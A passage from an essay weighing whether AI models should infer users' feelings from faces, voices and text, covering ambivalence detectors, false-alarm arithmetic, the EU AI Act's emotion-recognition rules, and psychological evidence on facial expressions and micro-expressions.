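Ambivalence is a stronger case than sarcasm for leaving the conflict open. A sarcastic remark has one intended meaning, which a clever enough system could find, but an ambivalent person may have no single feeling to find. For *BAH Dataset for Ambivalence/Hesitancy Recognition in Videos for Digital Behavioural Change*, researchers asked people to describe something they enjoy but wish they would stop doing. Someone who talks warmly about an evening cigarette while shaking their head has both positive and negative feelings about it, so labelling them as only positive or only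 negative would be wrong.

Ambivalence and hesitancy are hard to spot, even for experts. When three trained annotators labelled the same ten or so videos, their agreement on whether a video contained either state was 0.65 on the kappa scale, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Their agreement on exactly when it occurred was 0.41.

### A detector built on differences

Bekhouche and colleagues used these videos to build ConflictAwareAH, a program that decides whether a video contains ambivalence or hesitancy. It works in four steps:

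1. Three encoders process the channels separately. One receives 16 consecutive frames of the person's face, another the sound and the third a transcript of the whole video.
2. The program condenses each encoder's output into a list of 768 numbers. Call the lists v for video, a for audio and t for text.
3. It subtracts the lists from each other in pairs and ignores the signs, which gives |v − a|, |v − t| and |a − t|. If v began with 0.9 and 0.2 and t began with −0.5 and 0.3, then |v − t| would begin with 1.4 and 0.1.
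4. One classifier receives all six lists and gives a probability of ambivalence or hesitancy. Another receives only t. The final probability is 0.4 times the first classifier's answer plus 0.6 times the text classifier's.

A large gap between a person's face and words suggests ambivalence, while a small one is evidence that the person is consistent.

Bekhouche and colleagues report macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for detecting ambivalence or hesitancy and for detecting its absence. Labelling every video "present" would score about 0.38 on their test set of 525 videos. ConflictAwareAH scored 0.694 on that set and 0.715 on another 161 videos whose labels competition organisers had withheld. The best earlier system that combined the three channels had scored 0.593.

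These are good results for such a subtle state, but the differences contributed little to them. A single trained version scored 0.690 with the differences and 0.681 without them, a gap too small to rely on with 525 videos. The text classifier alone scored 0.700. Bekhouche and colleagues argue that text-only models find ambivalence too readily, because people in interviews use hedging language even when they aren't ambivalent. On 124 videos set aside for tuning, the F1 score for the absence of ambivalence rose from 0.670 with text alone to 0.716 with the face, the voice and the differences added. Because all three were added at once, this comparison can't show that the differences were responsible.

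The differences may be weak for technical reasons. The encoders were trained separately, so the fifth number in v need not describe the same thing as the fifth number in t, and 778 training videos may be too few to align them. The face encoder also receives only 16 frames, which at 24 frames a second cover two-thirds of a second of a video that lasts 27 seconds on average. But taking five such stretches didn't improve the score, so the short samples can't be the whole explanation.

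I take ConflictAwareAH as evidence that software can detect ambivalence mainly from what people say. That doesn't help much when the user says "I'm fine, let's carry on", which contains no ambivalent wording such as "I suppose" or "I want to, but".

### When models disagree, so do people

A system can also notice a conflict by comparing separate models' answers. In *Mixed Signals*, Srikanth, Chen and Hirschberg (2025) examined whether people also find the cases where models disagree difficult. They trained separate models on the words, sound and picture of 1,718 speech segments from YouTube videos, and another model on all three. Annotators had labelled each segment as empathetic or neutral.

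Next, they picked 204 clips, some on which a single-channel model and the combined model gave the same answer and some on which they differed. Two people judged each clip from one channel and then again from the full recording. The table gives their agreement with each other, again as kappa:

| Which models were right | People's agreement from one channel | People's agreement from the full recording |
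|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.379 | 0.646 |
| Neither | 0.225 | 0.329 |
| Only the single-channel model | 0.301 | 0.164 |
| Only the combined model | 0.482 | 0.218 |

The extra channels increased agreement between the two people when the models agreed, and reduced it when the models disagreed. If two people with the full recording can't agree, an assistant shouldn't be confident in its own reading, and checking whether models disagree is an easy way to find such cases.

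The study is small, with about 50 clips in each row and two judges, one of them an author. It also measured whether speakers were expressing empathy, not what they felt. The pattern may have arisen because the clips were vague rather than contradictory, since any two classifiers are most likely to disagree on borderline cases. Srikanth and colleagues found that the clips on which the models disagreed had calmer voices, and that the combined model was much less certain about them.

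The assistant doesn't know how the person feels, whether their signals really conflict or they simply have a quiet voice. But only someone with a real conflict can explain it when asked, while a user who simply has a quiet voice will be puzzled by the question.

### Four replies to the user

An assistant that has noticed the mismatch still has to say something. Here is how four possible replies would work for a user who is hiding bad news and for one who only has a bad back:

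| Reply | Example | If the user is hiding bad news | If the user has a bad back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the mismatch | "Great. What's your postcode?" | They keep their privacy but get no help | The reply is fine |
| Announce a diagnosis | "You seem upset." | They must admit it or lie again | They must correct the assistant |
| Adjust tone silently | The postcode question, asked more gently | They may find it kind or patronising | They may not notice |
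| Ask an open question | "Sure. Anything you'd like to do differently?" | They can say no, or ask to finish tomorrow | They can ask for a break |

Ignoring the mismatch respects the user's request and does no harm when "I'm fine" is true. But it fails the sarcastic user, who wanted the assistant to notice.

Telling someone what they seem to feel is better supported by evidence than I would have guessed, at least between people. *Emotional acknowledgment* (Yu, Berg and Zlatev, 2021) reports six studies of remarks like "You seem upset" at work, including a field study with hospital employees. People trusted colleagues who made such remarks more than colleagues who didn't, especially when the emotion was negative. Mislabelling a positive emotion as negative still earned more trust than saying nothing, but mislabelling a negative emotion as positive didn't.

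Yu and colleagues suggest that people trust someone who says "You seem upset" because the speaker has offered to spend time and effort on whatever comes next. An assistant gives up nothing by saying this, so its users may not respond in the same way. The studies also concerned emotions that people displayed, whereas the user with bad news is trying to hide theirs.

The silent approach is the most developed technically. *Sympatheia* (Dindar, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a voice assistant that adapts both its words and its delivery to the user's emotion. The assistant can infer the emotion from speech, or a separate program can estimate it from the face or heart signals and add two numbers, valence and arousal, to the assistant's instructions. To teach the assistant to use those numbers, the team wrote 500 neutral requests and paired each with 12 replies, one per emotion. On neutral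 requests, an AI judge gave the assistant's replies an average empathy score of 4.37, against 1.76 for the model it was built from. Some of that gap presumably comes from testing the assistant on the same kind of material it was trained on.

Users seem to like emotionally adapted replies. In *Exploring Emotion-Sensitive LLM-Based Conversational AI* (2025), people rated an emotionally sensitive chatbot as more trustworthy and supportive than an insensitive one. In *How Would You Like Your AI to Respond?*, 51 people compared replies at three levels of emotional intensity across twelve situations. They often valued deep empathy but preferred a more moderate reply in some situations.

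Someone who wants to keep the conflict open can object to silent adjustment on two grounds. First, it can erase the conflict just as averaging does. Dindar and colleagues convert a classifier's probabilities into an average position on the valence scale, so a face that is equally likely to be content or anxious can come out as neutral. Second, the user can't easily correct a guess the assistant never states. Someone with back pain may not understand why the assistant is speaking to them as if they were grieving.

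An open question can't name the wrong emotion because it doesn't name one, and the same wording works whether the cause is a crashed form, a sore back or mixed feelings. The assistant should first agree to the user's request, for example by saying "Sure", so that answering the question isn't a condition for getting help.

### How often would the question be needless?

The practical objection to asking is that detectors make mistakes. *Multimodal Ambivalence and Hesitancy Recognition with Bidirectional Audio–Text Cross-Attention* (Gu, Luo and Guo, 2026) gives the sort of error rates a developer could expect. Its program, which uses the words and voice from the same Canadian videos, flagged 258 of the 318 test videos that contained ambivalence or hesitancy (81%), but also 86 of the 207 that didn't (42%).

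Suppose an assistant checks each user once and asks a question whenever the program raises a flag. Suppose also that the error rates stay the same outside the interviews, which is probably optimistic, and that a question is needless if the user isn't ambivalent or hesitant. If p is the share of users who are, then

needless share = 0.42 × (1 − p) / (0.42 × (1 − p) + 0.81 × p).

For 1,000 users, this gives:

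| Users who are ambivalent or hesitant | Useful questions | Needless questions | Needless share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (about the share in the test videos) | 486 | 168 | 26% |
| 30% | 243 | 294 | 55% |
| 10% | 81 | 378 | 82% |
| 2% | 16 | 412 | 96% |

Every row uses the same program. It does well in interviews designed to bring out ambivalence, but most people filling in a form aren't ambivalent about it, so most of its questions would go to people with nothing to discuss.

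Needless questions may still be worthwhile if missing the problem is bad enough. If missing distress is 20 times as bad as asking a needless question, as assumed earlier, an assistant should ask whenever the chance of hidden distress exceeds about 5%. A flagged user's chance of being ambivalent or hesitant is above that threshold in the 10% row, at 18%, but below it in the 2% row, at about 4%. But the 20-to-1 ratio was a guess about distress, and failing to notice that someone is hesitant about a tax form does much less harm. If a missed case were only as bad as a needless question, the chance would have to exceed 50%. Only the top two rows come close to that, and the 30% row falls just short, at 45%.

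These figures are also based on one check per user. If the assistant checked every minute, a user with nothing on their mind would get about four questions in ten minutes. They might start to answer "I'm fine" without thinking, which would make the answers less informative.

If the errors were independent, waiting for three flags in a row before asking would cut the share of needless questions in the 10% row from 82% to 56%, but the assistant would then catch only 53 of the 100 users who were ambivalent or hesitant. In practice the improvement would be smaller, because a user who naturally pauses a lot will trigger the same false alarm every time. Asking at most once per conversation, and accepting the answer, is a simpler way to limit the nuisance.

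Privacy is a harder problem because some users hide a feeling they don't want to discuss, and any question shows them that they failed to hide it. *Advancing User-Voice Interaction* (2025) found that people tended to respond neutrally to angry, sad or frightened prompts, and interpreted this as restraint in negative situations. It therefore recommends that voice assistants adapt to context without overwhelming the user. If restraint is that common, users who speak in a flat voice will often prefer not to be asked.

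Defenders of asking can argue that an open question lets users avoid discussing their feelings, since "No, let's carry on" reveals nothing. But this works partly because the assistant doesn't say why it is asking. Users who don't know that their face prompted the question can't object to the assistant reading it. "You looked tense, so I wondered whether you wanted a break" would be more honest but more intrusive.

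I think it's best for the assistant to ask users once, at the start, whether they want it to check how they feel, for example, "Would you like me to offer a break if you sound tired?" Nobody is hiding anything at that moment, and the assistant needn't analyse users who say no. This wouldn't satisfy people who think the assistant shouldn't make such inferences at all, and the law restricts these inferences in some settings.

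### What current assistants do with a user's tone

To ask a sensible question, an assistant first has to detect the user's tone and use it. *EchoMind* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested this ability in 12 models that take in speech. It used 1,137 short remarks whose words did not reveal the speaker's state, recorded in different voices, such as tired, sad or neutral. Any suitable change in a model's reply therefore had to come from the sound.

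GPT-4o scored the replies from 1 to 5. OpenAI's GPT-4o-Audio did best overall, with 4.37 for fitting the conversation but only 3.42 for using information from the voice. No model averaged above 4 on the second measure. When the researchers told three of the models what the vocal cue was, their scores for using it rose by 0.76 to 1.10 points, and GPT-4o-Audio reached 4.45. Much of the shortfall therefore came from failing to detect the cue. But detecting the cue isn't always enough, as the title of *Voice-Native LLMs Hear Frustration but Do Not Listen to It* (2026) indicates.

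EchoMind tested models from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better. The automatic judge, GPT-4o, was also stricter than people. On a sample of replies, human evaluators gave GPT-4o-Audio 4.27 for using the voice, while GPT-4o gave it 3.66.

A high score on this measure isn't always desirable, either. Replies score higher when they incorporate the speaker's vocal state, so an assistant that detected the user's tiredness but chose not to respond to it, because the user had said "let's carry on", would score no better than one that had missed it.

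The companies' documents describe a mixture of silent adjustment and special treatment for serious distress. According to Google Cloud's *Configure Gemini capabilities*, developers must switch on affective dialog, which adapts replies to the user's expression, for Gemini 2.5 Flash's live audio model. The setting doesn't apply to the newer Gemini 3.8 Live. Google Cloud notes that another optional feature, which lets the model decide when to speak, is built into the newer model, but it doesn't say the same of affective dialog, so it's unclear whether Gemini 3.8 Live adapts to emotion by default.

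OpenAI's commitments are clearest for distress. According to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI worked with more than 170 mental health experts to help ChatGPT recognise signs of distress, respond with care and direct people to real-world support. OpenAI reports that this reduced unsatisfactory responses by 65–80%. The work was meant for situations very different from a strained look while someone fills in a form.

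OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-Live-1 in the API* explains that, for ordinary conversation, developers can set a voice agent's tone, pace and style through its instructions. A developer could therefore instruct the form assistant to offer a break, but this would help only if the model detected the flat voice.

GPT-Live-1 became ChatGPT's default voice model for paying users in July 2026, initially without video, so it couldn't have received the strained look. But OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) describes an ability that would help with the flat "I'm fine". The model listens continuously, follows pauses and changes in pace, and decides from moment to moment whether to speak. An assistant like this could wait a second longer before asking for the postcode. That would give the user room to say more, and someone with nothing to add would hardly notice the pause.

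## The case against inferring feelings from faces and voices

Some people think an assistant should not infer feelings from faces and voices. They object even to a tactful response, such as waiting a second longer when a user's voice sounds flat, because the assistant is still acting on something the user didn't put into words. If the assistant makes no such guesses, it never has to decide which channel to trust. Part of their case is scientific, since faces may not show feelings in the way these guesses assume. The rest is ethical, and much of it would stand even if the guesses were right.

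### Faces as moves in a conversation

The psychologist Alan Fridlund developed the behavioural ecology view of facial displays in the early 1990s. Patterson and colleagues, who include Fridlund and Carlos Crivelli, defend it against the theory that each basic emotion has its own facial expression. In their account, a display signals what a person may do next, and people use displays to influence each other. A pout is a request for help or reassurance, whether or not the person is sad, and a scowl presses the other person to back down.

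The idea comes from research on animals. In the 1950s and 1960s, biologists treated animal displays as automatic reactions, but a later generation found that animals adapt them to the social situation. They reasoned that an animal that kept sending signals to its own disadvantage wouldn't survive long. This counts against leakage, because showing hidden fear to a rival would be a handicap. It doesn't rule leakage out, because signalling only has to help the animal on balance, and it can do that despite occasional harmful slips.

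An apparent leak may then be two social moves at once. Patterson and colleagues describe parents who glare at a child for raiding the cookie jar while briefly smiling. A leakage theorist would say that the smile betrays amusement under the anger. On the behavioural ecology view, the parents glare to press the point and smile to show approval of the child's cleverness. The user with the form might likewise be asking to carry on and, with a strained look, asking the assistant to go easy, without a hidden feeling behind either request.

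The user's strained look might be a comment on the form rather than a sign of the user's own state. If you ask a friend how a film was and she frowns, the frown probably expresses her opinion of the film. Patterson and colleagues extend this to people who are alone and make faces while cursing a computer as if it could respond.

This is a good reason for an assistant not to say "You seem upset". It is a weaker reason to ignore the face, since a person who uses an expression as a social move may well want a response to it. Those who think the assistant should still not act on the face can answer that an expression's meaning depends on who the people are, their history and the setting, and that an assistant knows little about these.

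The theory also has a problem with evidence. Patterson and colleagues call leakage "unverified and probably unverifiable", but nobody can observe an intention directly either, and the parent's smile could express both approval and amusement. *Spontaneous facial expressivity predicts real-world social network size and richness*, a study of facial behaviour in filmed conversations, is more cautious. It treats the evidence linking expressions to felt emotion as weak, but doesn't assume that faces can't convey emotion.

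### Secrecy and manipulation

If a future system could read feelings perfectly from faces and voices, the scientific objection would disappear, but the system would also be a better tool for exploiting users. An insurer's assistant could notice when a customer sounded worried and offer more expensive cover at that moment, even though the customer, unlike one who types "I'm worried", had not chosen to tell the insurer.

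Secrecy makes this worse because, as with silent adjustments of tone, people who don't know about the analysis can't object to it or switch off the microphone. The European Commission warns that people are increasingly exposed to emotion recognition without their knowledge.

A company that reads your face can store the reading, combine it with thousands of others and use it in a decision about you. People also read each other's faces without permission all day, but a colleague who notices your strained look usually forgets it, and you can read the colleague's face in return.

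### Errors that fall on some people more than others

Systems that infer feelings from faces rely on an assumption about how faces typically express them, which doesn't hold for everyone. *Being facially expressive is socially advantageous* lists autism, Parkinson's disease and facial paralysis as conditions that may make people's expressions atypical. A classifier could label a face that moves little as neutral or unhappy, whatever the person feels.

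Weighting the channels by recording quality wouldn't help, because the camera may have a sharp picture of that face. A system could learn what is normal for each user, or ask about medical conditions at the start. But then people with a disability would have to disclose it, or put up with wrong guesses at first, to get the same service as everyone else.

The meaning of an expression can also depend on culture. Patterson and colleagues report that early studies treated expressions as universal even when people in other cultures matched a face to the expected emotion as little as 40% to 50% of the time. About 90% of people are right-handed, yet right-handedness isn't considered universal. The match rates also depended on how Westernised the people were. In later work among the Trobriand Islanders of Papua New Guinea, people understood the standard "fear" face as a threat. An assistant that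 used the Western label there might mistake a threat for fear and try to reassure the person.

These studies tested how people interpret faces, so they don't give error rates for AI. A clearer measurement of uneven error comes from the study of tweets mentioned earlier, *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger*, with its false-anger rates of 25% for General American English and 60% for African American Vernacular English. Suppose that nine-tenths of a company's users write in the first dialect and one-tenth in the second. The overall error rate would be

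0.9 × 25% + 0.1 × 60% = 28.5%.

The overall figure was close to the figure for the majority, so a developer who checked only the overall figure would not notice that the error rate was more than twice as high for the minority.

The model in that study used only text, so the study shows both that emotion recognition can fail one group far more often than another and that relying on words doesn't avoid the problem. Uneven error rates are therefore a reason to be careful with every channel. They are a reason to avoid inferring feelings from faces and voices in particular only if the gaps between groups are larger there, which a study of tweets can't show.

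### What the EU AI Act prohibits and permits

The European Union has turned part of this case into law. Its AI Act, which sets stricter rules for riskier uses of AI, defines an emotion recognition system as one intended to identify or infer people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data. Biometric data comes from technical processing of physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics, such as a face or a voice. EU data protection law uses the term only for data that can identify someone. According to the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), the AI Act has no such condition, so its rules cover a system that infers emotion from a flat voice even if it can't identify the speaker.

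Three sets of rules apply, with different starting dates:

| Rule | What it covers | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Ban | Inferring emotions in workplaces and education, except for medical or safety reasons | 2 February 2025 |
| Duty to inform | Lawful emotion recognition: the organisation using it must tell the people exposed to it | 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk duties | Emotion recognition outside the ban | 2 December 2027 |

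The last date was originally 2 August 2026, but an amendment known as the AI Omnibus postponed it by 16 months. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The law firm VdA notes that it did not postpone the duty to inform people about emotion recognition. An assistant in the EU can therefore no longer adjust its tone to a user's inferred mood without telling the user.

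Whether a system may infer emotions from the face or voice of the user with the form depends largely on who provides the form. This is illegal if an employer provides it to a job applicant, or a university to someone seeking admission, but the ban doesn't apply if a bank provides it to a customer. The *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* make the same distinction within a single phone call. A call centre may use voice recognition to detect a customer's anger, but not that of its own staff. The reason is the imbalance of power between employers and workers, or schools and students.

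The exception for medical and safety reasons is narrow. The European Commission limits medical uses to certified medical devices, and safety uses to protecting life and health. An employer may measure stress in someone who operates dangerous machinery, but may not use a system to detect burnout or depression. The ban would therefore also stop an AI office assistant from saying "You sound tense. Would you like a break?" based on someone's voice. The person's prior consent wouldn't change this, because the ban has no exception for consent.

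These guidelines are not binding. The EU's Court of Justice has the final word, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025). The Act's definition of emotion recognition mentions "emotions or intentions", but the ban mentions only emotions. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* concludes that the ban seems to leave out intentions, while the European Commission wants to include them. If the Commission is right, an employer can't avoid the ban by describing a scowl as a social move, as the behavioural ecology view does. Calling the result an attitude wouldn't avoid it either, because the Commission counts detecting an "angry attitude" as emotion recognition.

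### Where text ends and biometric data begins

The Act treats the three channels differently. Inferring emotion from the content of written or typed text does not count as emotion recognition, because the content isn't biometric data. Inferring it from the way someone types does. Here is how the definition would probably apply to things an assistant might do with the user's answer:

| What the system does | Emotion recognition under the Act? |
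|---|---|
| Infers sadness from a typed message | No |
| Infers sadness from the rhythm of the typing | Yes |
| Registers that the user is frowning, and nothing more | No |
| Concludes from the frown that the user is unhappy | Yes |
| Concludes from a slow voice that the user is tired | No, because fatigue is a physical state |
| Averages the emotions inferred from words, voice and face | Yes |

A transcript of speech presumably counts as text, although the Commission's examples cover only writing and typing. If so, the definition would exclude a cascade that infers distress from the transcript but include a system that also uses the sound.

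Splitting the work between programs doesn't change this. Wilson Sonsini's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High-Risk Under EU AI Act* (2026) explains that several AI systems whose outputs influence a decision count as one system when regulators classify risk. In late fusion, for example, the text classifier doesn't need biometric data, but the combined system does, even if it gives the face a weight of only 0.1.

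The exclusion of physical states is hard to apply. A strained look could mean a sore back or bad news. A system that labelled the person "in pain" would be outside the definition, but to choose that label it would have to consider distress as an alternative. If it gave a probability to each, it would be inferring an emotion.

These rules give developers a legal reason to trust words, whether or not words are the best evidence. People choose their words for a reader but don't choose most of what their faces do, which is a reason to protect faces more. But an insurer could also exploit worry inferred from a typed message, and the tweet study shows that text models make uneven errors too. A developer who uses only text to fall outside the definition avoids some legal duties but may still cause the harms that motivated them.

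General-purpose assistants are the hardest case, because the definition of emotion recognition depends on a system's purpose. An omni-modal model processes the user's voice to work out what they said, but the same tokens also carry any flatness in their tone. The European Commission says AI companions are not high-risk as a category, but may become so if their makers intend them to infer emotions from voice or video calls. Paul Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* advises companies that sell multi-purpose systems to exclude high-risk uses consistently in their technical documents, marketing and contracts, or the stricter duties will apply. A company that advertised its assistant as sensitive to users' moods would find it hard to claim that it had excluded emotion recognition.

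### What refraining would cost

The most basic objection to this case is that tone conveys part of what people mean. An assistant that ignored it could miss a sarcastic user's complaint about a crashed form.

Someone who opposes inferring feelings could allow tone as evidence of what a sentence means but not of how the speaker feels. This works well for a question that differs from a statement only in its rising pitch. Sarcasm is harder, because the assistant can't recognise the complaint without inferring that the user is annoyed. It could infer this from the crash alone, since it knows that the form has failed three times, but often it won't have such a record of what went wrong.

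Refusing to infer feelings from faces and voices also fails people who say less than they need to, such as the hospital patients in Busch and colleagues' study who denied suicidal thoughts. The European Commission accepts that emotion recognition has benefits in medical care and safety, and mentions suicide prevention among its uses. It also allows systems that help employees or students with autism, for instance to understand colleagues' emotions. A ban may benefit people with autism whose faces a classifier misreads, but others with autism may want a machine to interpret faces for them.

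These cases support exceptions more than general permission. A clinic can choose a tested device, tell patients about it and have staff check its warnings, but an assistant for tax forms usually has none of these safeguards. The argument from hidden distress is therefore strongest where the law already allows some inference of emotions.

Ignoring a person's tone of voice is harder in practice than ignoring their face. A developer can avoid sending the camera picture to the model, but the model needs the sound to work out the words. An instruction to ignore the tone may not be enough, since the tone can affect a reply without the model ever naming an emotion. This influence would be hard to detect from a single reply, but a developer could look for it by giving the model the same sentence many times in a cheerful and a flat voice and comparing the replies. Finding information about the voice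 inside the model wouldn't prove that the assistant had used it, because such information can be present without affecting the answers.

The surest way to keep an assistant from inferring feelings from faces and voices is to return to the cascade and give it only the transcript. But the assistant would then miss the rising pitch of a question as well as the strain in a voice, and it would take the sarcastic user literally and cheerfully ask for their postcode.

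## Does a contradicting face or voice show what a person feels?

An assistant that works only from a transcript loses whatever the face and voice would have added. How much it loses depends on two numbers. The hit rate is how often a face shows a certain look when the person has the feeling in question, and the false-alarm rate is how often it shows the same look when they don't. Dividing one by the other gives a ratio that turns the odds before the look into the odds after it:

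odds after = odds before × (hit rate / false-alarm rate).

The argument for acting on a strained face assumed an invented ratio of 3. Psychologists have collected a good deal of evidence that could replace it.

### How often a face matches a feeling

*Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) reviews what people's faces do during anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. Each emotion has an expected face, such as a scowl for anger. In a typical experiment, researchers show people a film clip or photograph meant to produce an emotion, ask them what they feel, and code their facial movements. A meta-analysis of 76 such studies, with 4,487 participants, found the expected face in 22% of emotional episodes on average, with a range of 11% to 35% across emotions.

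So the hit rate is low, and most of the studies didn't publish a false-alarm rate. The table shows how much depends on that rate. It uses a hit rate of 22% and the earlier assumption that 3% of users are hiding distress.

| False-alarm rate (invented) | Ratio | Chance of hidden distress if the look appears | Chance if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.4 | 12% | 2.5% |
| 11% | 2 | 5.8% | 2.6% |
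| 22% | 1 | 3% | 3% |

In every row, the absence of the look barely changes the estimate. A relaxed face is therefore poor evidence that a user is fine.

False alarms seem to be common. People can deliberately produce a Duchenne smile, which raises the cheeks as well as the corners of the lips, when they aren't happy, though many psychologists took it for a spontaneous sign of real happiness. Barrett and colleagues describe two studies of judo fighters who had just won a match. In one, 8 of 55 winners smiled this way, and in the other, 25 of 119 did. Whether a fighter was interacting with an audience predicted the smile better than how happy the fighter reported being.

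Concealment is unlikely to be the main reason people's faces often don't show the expected expression. Emotion Researcher's *Moving on from the Basic Emotion Theory of Facial Expressions* describes a study of three-year-olds, who have had little practice at hiding their feelings. The children showed the expected expression in 27% of cases for joy, 11% for fear, 5% for surprise and none for anger.

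Durán and Fernández-Dols (2021), in *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?*, concluded that the six emotions do not reliably occur with their expected faces. The average co-occurrence was 0.13 when they counted only complete expected faces and 0.23 when they included partial ones. The correlation between the intensity of the reported emotion and the intensity of the face was 0.30.

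Defenders of Ekman's theory that basic emotions have their own expressions drew the opposite conclusion from the same numbers. In *Emotions Do Reliably Co-Occur With Predicted Facial Signals*, Witkower, Rule and Tracy (2023) point out that the association is larger than 76% of the meta-analytic effects in personality and social psychology. They think it would have been larger still if the meta-analysis had not left some studies out of its main analyses, including those that follow the same person over time.

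Both sides can be right, because a correlation of 0.30 is strong evidence that feelings affect faces but not much help in guessing what one person feels. Suppose people's ratings of their own sadness typically differ from the average by 2 points on a ten-point scale. Guesses based on how sad each face looked would still typically be wrong by 2 × √(1 − 0.30²), or 1.9 points.

The complaint about following one person over time matters more for an assistant. *The tie that binds?* (2005) describes an experiment that measured feelings and facial behaviour second by second while people watched a film that was by turns amusing and sad. Within each person, the two were highly associated. A change in one user's face is therefore probably more informative than a comparison with other people's faces, and after ten minutes with a user, an assistant has earlier expressions to compare with. But the viewers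 had no obvious reason to hide their feelings.

The six expected faces may also miss a lot of what faces convey. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* covers 45,231 videos of people's reactions in North America, Europe and Japan. The researchers found 12 dimensions of facial expression that distinguish emotional experiences.

The link between face and feeling also varies between groups. *Facial expressions and emotional experience during social interaction in autism and schizophrenia* found no relationship between the two in people with schizophrenia, whose faces were often neutral. Among people with autism, those who reported more positive feelings had more positive expressions, with a correlation of 0.52. These analyses were exploratory, but they suggest that using faces to find hidden distress in a psychiatric hospital may work least well for some of the patients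 there. *Weak subjective–facial coherence as a possible emotional coping in older adults* raises the possibility that a loose link between face and feeling helps older people cope.

There is less evidence about voices. El-Tawil and colleagues note that large speech collections rarely include speakers' reports of their own emotions. As described earlier, their models failed to predict how calm or excited speakers had felt, and this held across training set-ups. That failure is directly relevant to the user's flat voice, since flatness is mainly a lack of excitement.

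### Micro-expressions

People who believe in leakage can answer that ordinary expressions are the wrong evidence, and that micro-expressions are harder to control. Researchers first noticed micro-expressions when they played films of psychotherapy sessions in slow motion. A patient's face would go from a smile to a grimace and back within three to five frames, too fast to notice at normal speed.

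Ekman and Friesen's best-known test of the idea used nursing students. According to Patterson and colleagues, the students watched a pleasant film and truthfully described their reactions to an interviewer. They also watched a film of amputations and severe burns and tried to hide their distress while the interviewer asked questions like "Do you think I believe you?" Untrained judges who watched clips of the students' faces couldn't tell the honest interviews from the deceptive ones. A repetition ten years later produced similarly weak results.

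The researchers argued that the judges had missed expressions lasting between 1/25 and 1/5 of a second. They gave the recordings to four experienced facial analysts, whom they did not name, and reported that the analysts were right in most cases. Patterson and colleagues object that the report gave no procedure or criteria, and no assurance that the analysts didn't already know which interviews were deceptive. They also suggest that any brief expressions the analysts did find may have come from nursing students trying to look both caring and composed, rather than from hidden emotions. The two conditions also involved different films and questions, so the students' faces could have differed between them for reasons other than honesty.

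Porter and ten Brinke ran a more careful test in 2008. Their participants looked at emotional pictures and responded with either a genuine or a false expression, and the researchers coded the recordings frame by frame. *Training Emotion Recognition Accuracy* (Döllinger, Laukka and colleagues, 2021) reports that only about 22% of participants produced any micro-expressions, which made up 2% of all expressions. Each appeared in only the upper or the lower half of the face, and they were no more common in false displays than in sincere ones. If that is generally true, the likelihood ratio for a micro-expression is 1, and an assistant that detected one would learn nothing about whether the user was hiding a feeling.

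Laboratory pictures may not stir emotions strong enough to show through a false expression, so researchers also studied televised appeals by people whose relatives were missing. Courts later convicted half of these people of killing the relative. Micro-expressions were rare and about equally common in both halves, according to Matsumoto and Hwang (2018), in *Microexpressions Differentiate Truths From Lies About Future Malicious Intent*. Other facial movements were more informative. *Microexpressions Are Not the Best Way to Catch a Liar* reports that sincere pleaders more often contracted the muscles that draw down the brows and the corners of the mouth, while the killers more often showed traces of a smile. This is some of the best evidence that a face can give away a false emotion, and it doesn't depend on the movements being brief. Experiments disagree about which movements matter, though.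 In one, guilty people showed less contempt than innocent people, the opposite of what leakage would predict.

Even when a micro-expression occurs, people can easily miss it. *Hiding true emotions* (Iwasaki and Noguchi, 2016) found that a mouth movement such as a smile stops viewers from noticing a brief change in the eyes just before it, even if they are concentrating on the eyes. Software that processes every frame shouldn't have this problem.

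### Matsumoto and Hwang's contrary result

Matsumoto and Hwang think earlier studies failed because they defined micro-expressions too narrowly. In their own study, they counted any expression lasting up to half a second, because unconcealed expressions usually last at least that long.

Researchers randomly assigned 77 people either to steal a $100 check or just to look at it. Before reaching the check, everyone had to get past an interviewer in a security uniform, and people received more money if the interviewer believed them. Two experts who didn't know who was lying coded the faces. The table gives the number of people who showed at least one negative emotion while answering the three questions that required the thieves to lie (data from one person are missing).

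| Length of expression | Liars (of 40) | Truth-tellers (of 36) | People classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.2 seconds | 1 | 0 | 48.7% |
| Up to 0.4 seconds | 12 | 0 | 63.2% |
| Up to 0.5 seconds | 19 | 3 | 68.4% |
| Up to 6 seconds | 36 | 15 | 75.0% |

With a cut-off of half a second, the hit rate is 48% and the false-alarm rate 8%, a ratio of 5.7. This is the most favorable result for micro-expressions, but there are several reasons to discount it. Under the popular definition of 1/5 of a second or less, the whole experiment had only one negative expression. The researchers tried several cut-offs and combined five emotions because each was rare, and they warn that combined scores can exaggerate differences in small samples. They ask for a larger replication with the analysis fixed in advance. The liars may also have been nervous about being caught, while a user hiding bad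 news may not be.

Matsumoto and Hwang also have a commercial interest. In their 2019 commentary *Electrophysiological Evidence Reveals Differences between the Recognition of Microexpressions and Macroexpressions*, which recommends micro-expression reading as one skill for detecting lies, they declare that they work for Humintell, which sells related products. Their counts could still be right, but this is another reason to want a replication by people without a commercial interest.

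### Does training help people detect lies?

If micro-expressions reliably gave away lies, people who learned to spot them should catch more liars. Several trials have tested this, some with the training tool that Ekman's company sells. Döllinger and colleagues describe one by Zloteanu and colleagues, in which people who were better at recognising micro-expressions were no better at telling true statements from false ones, and training made no difference. In another, by Jordan and colleagues, people watched videos of real liars with a lot at stake. The trained group, the untrained group and a group given bogus training all scored below chance.

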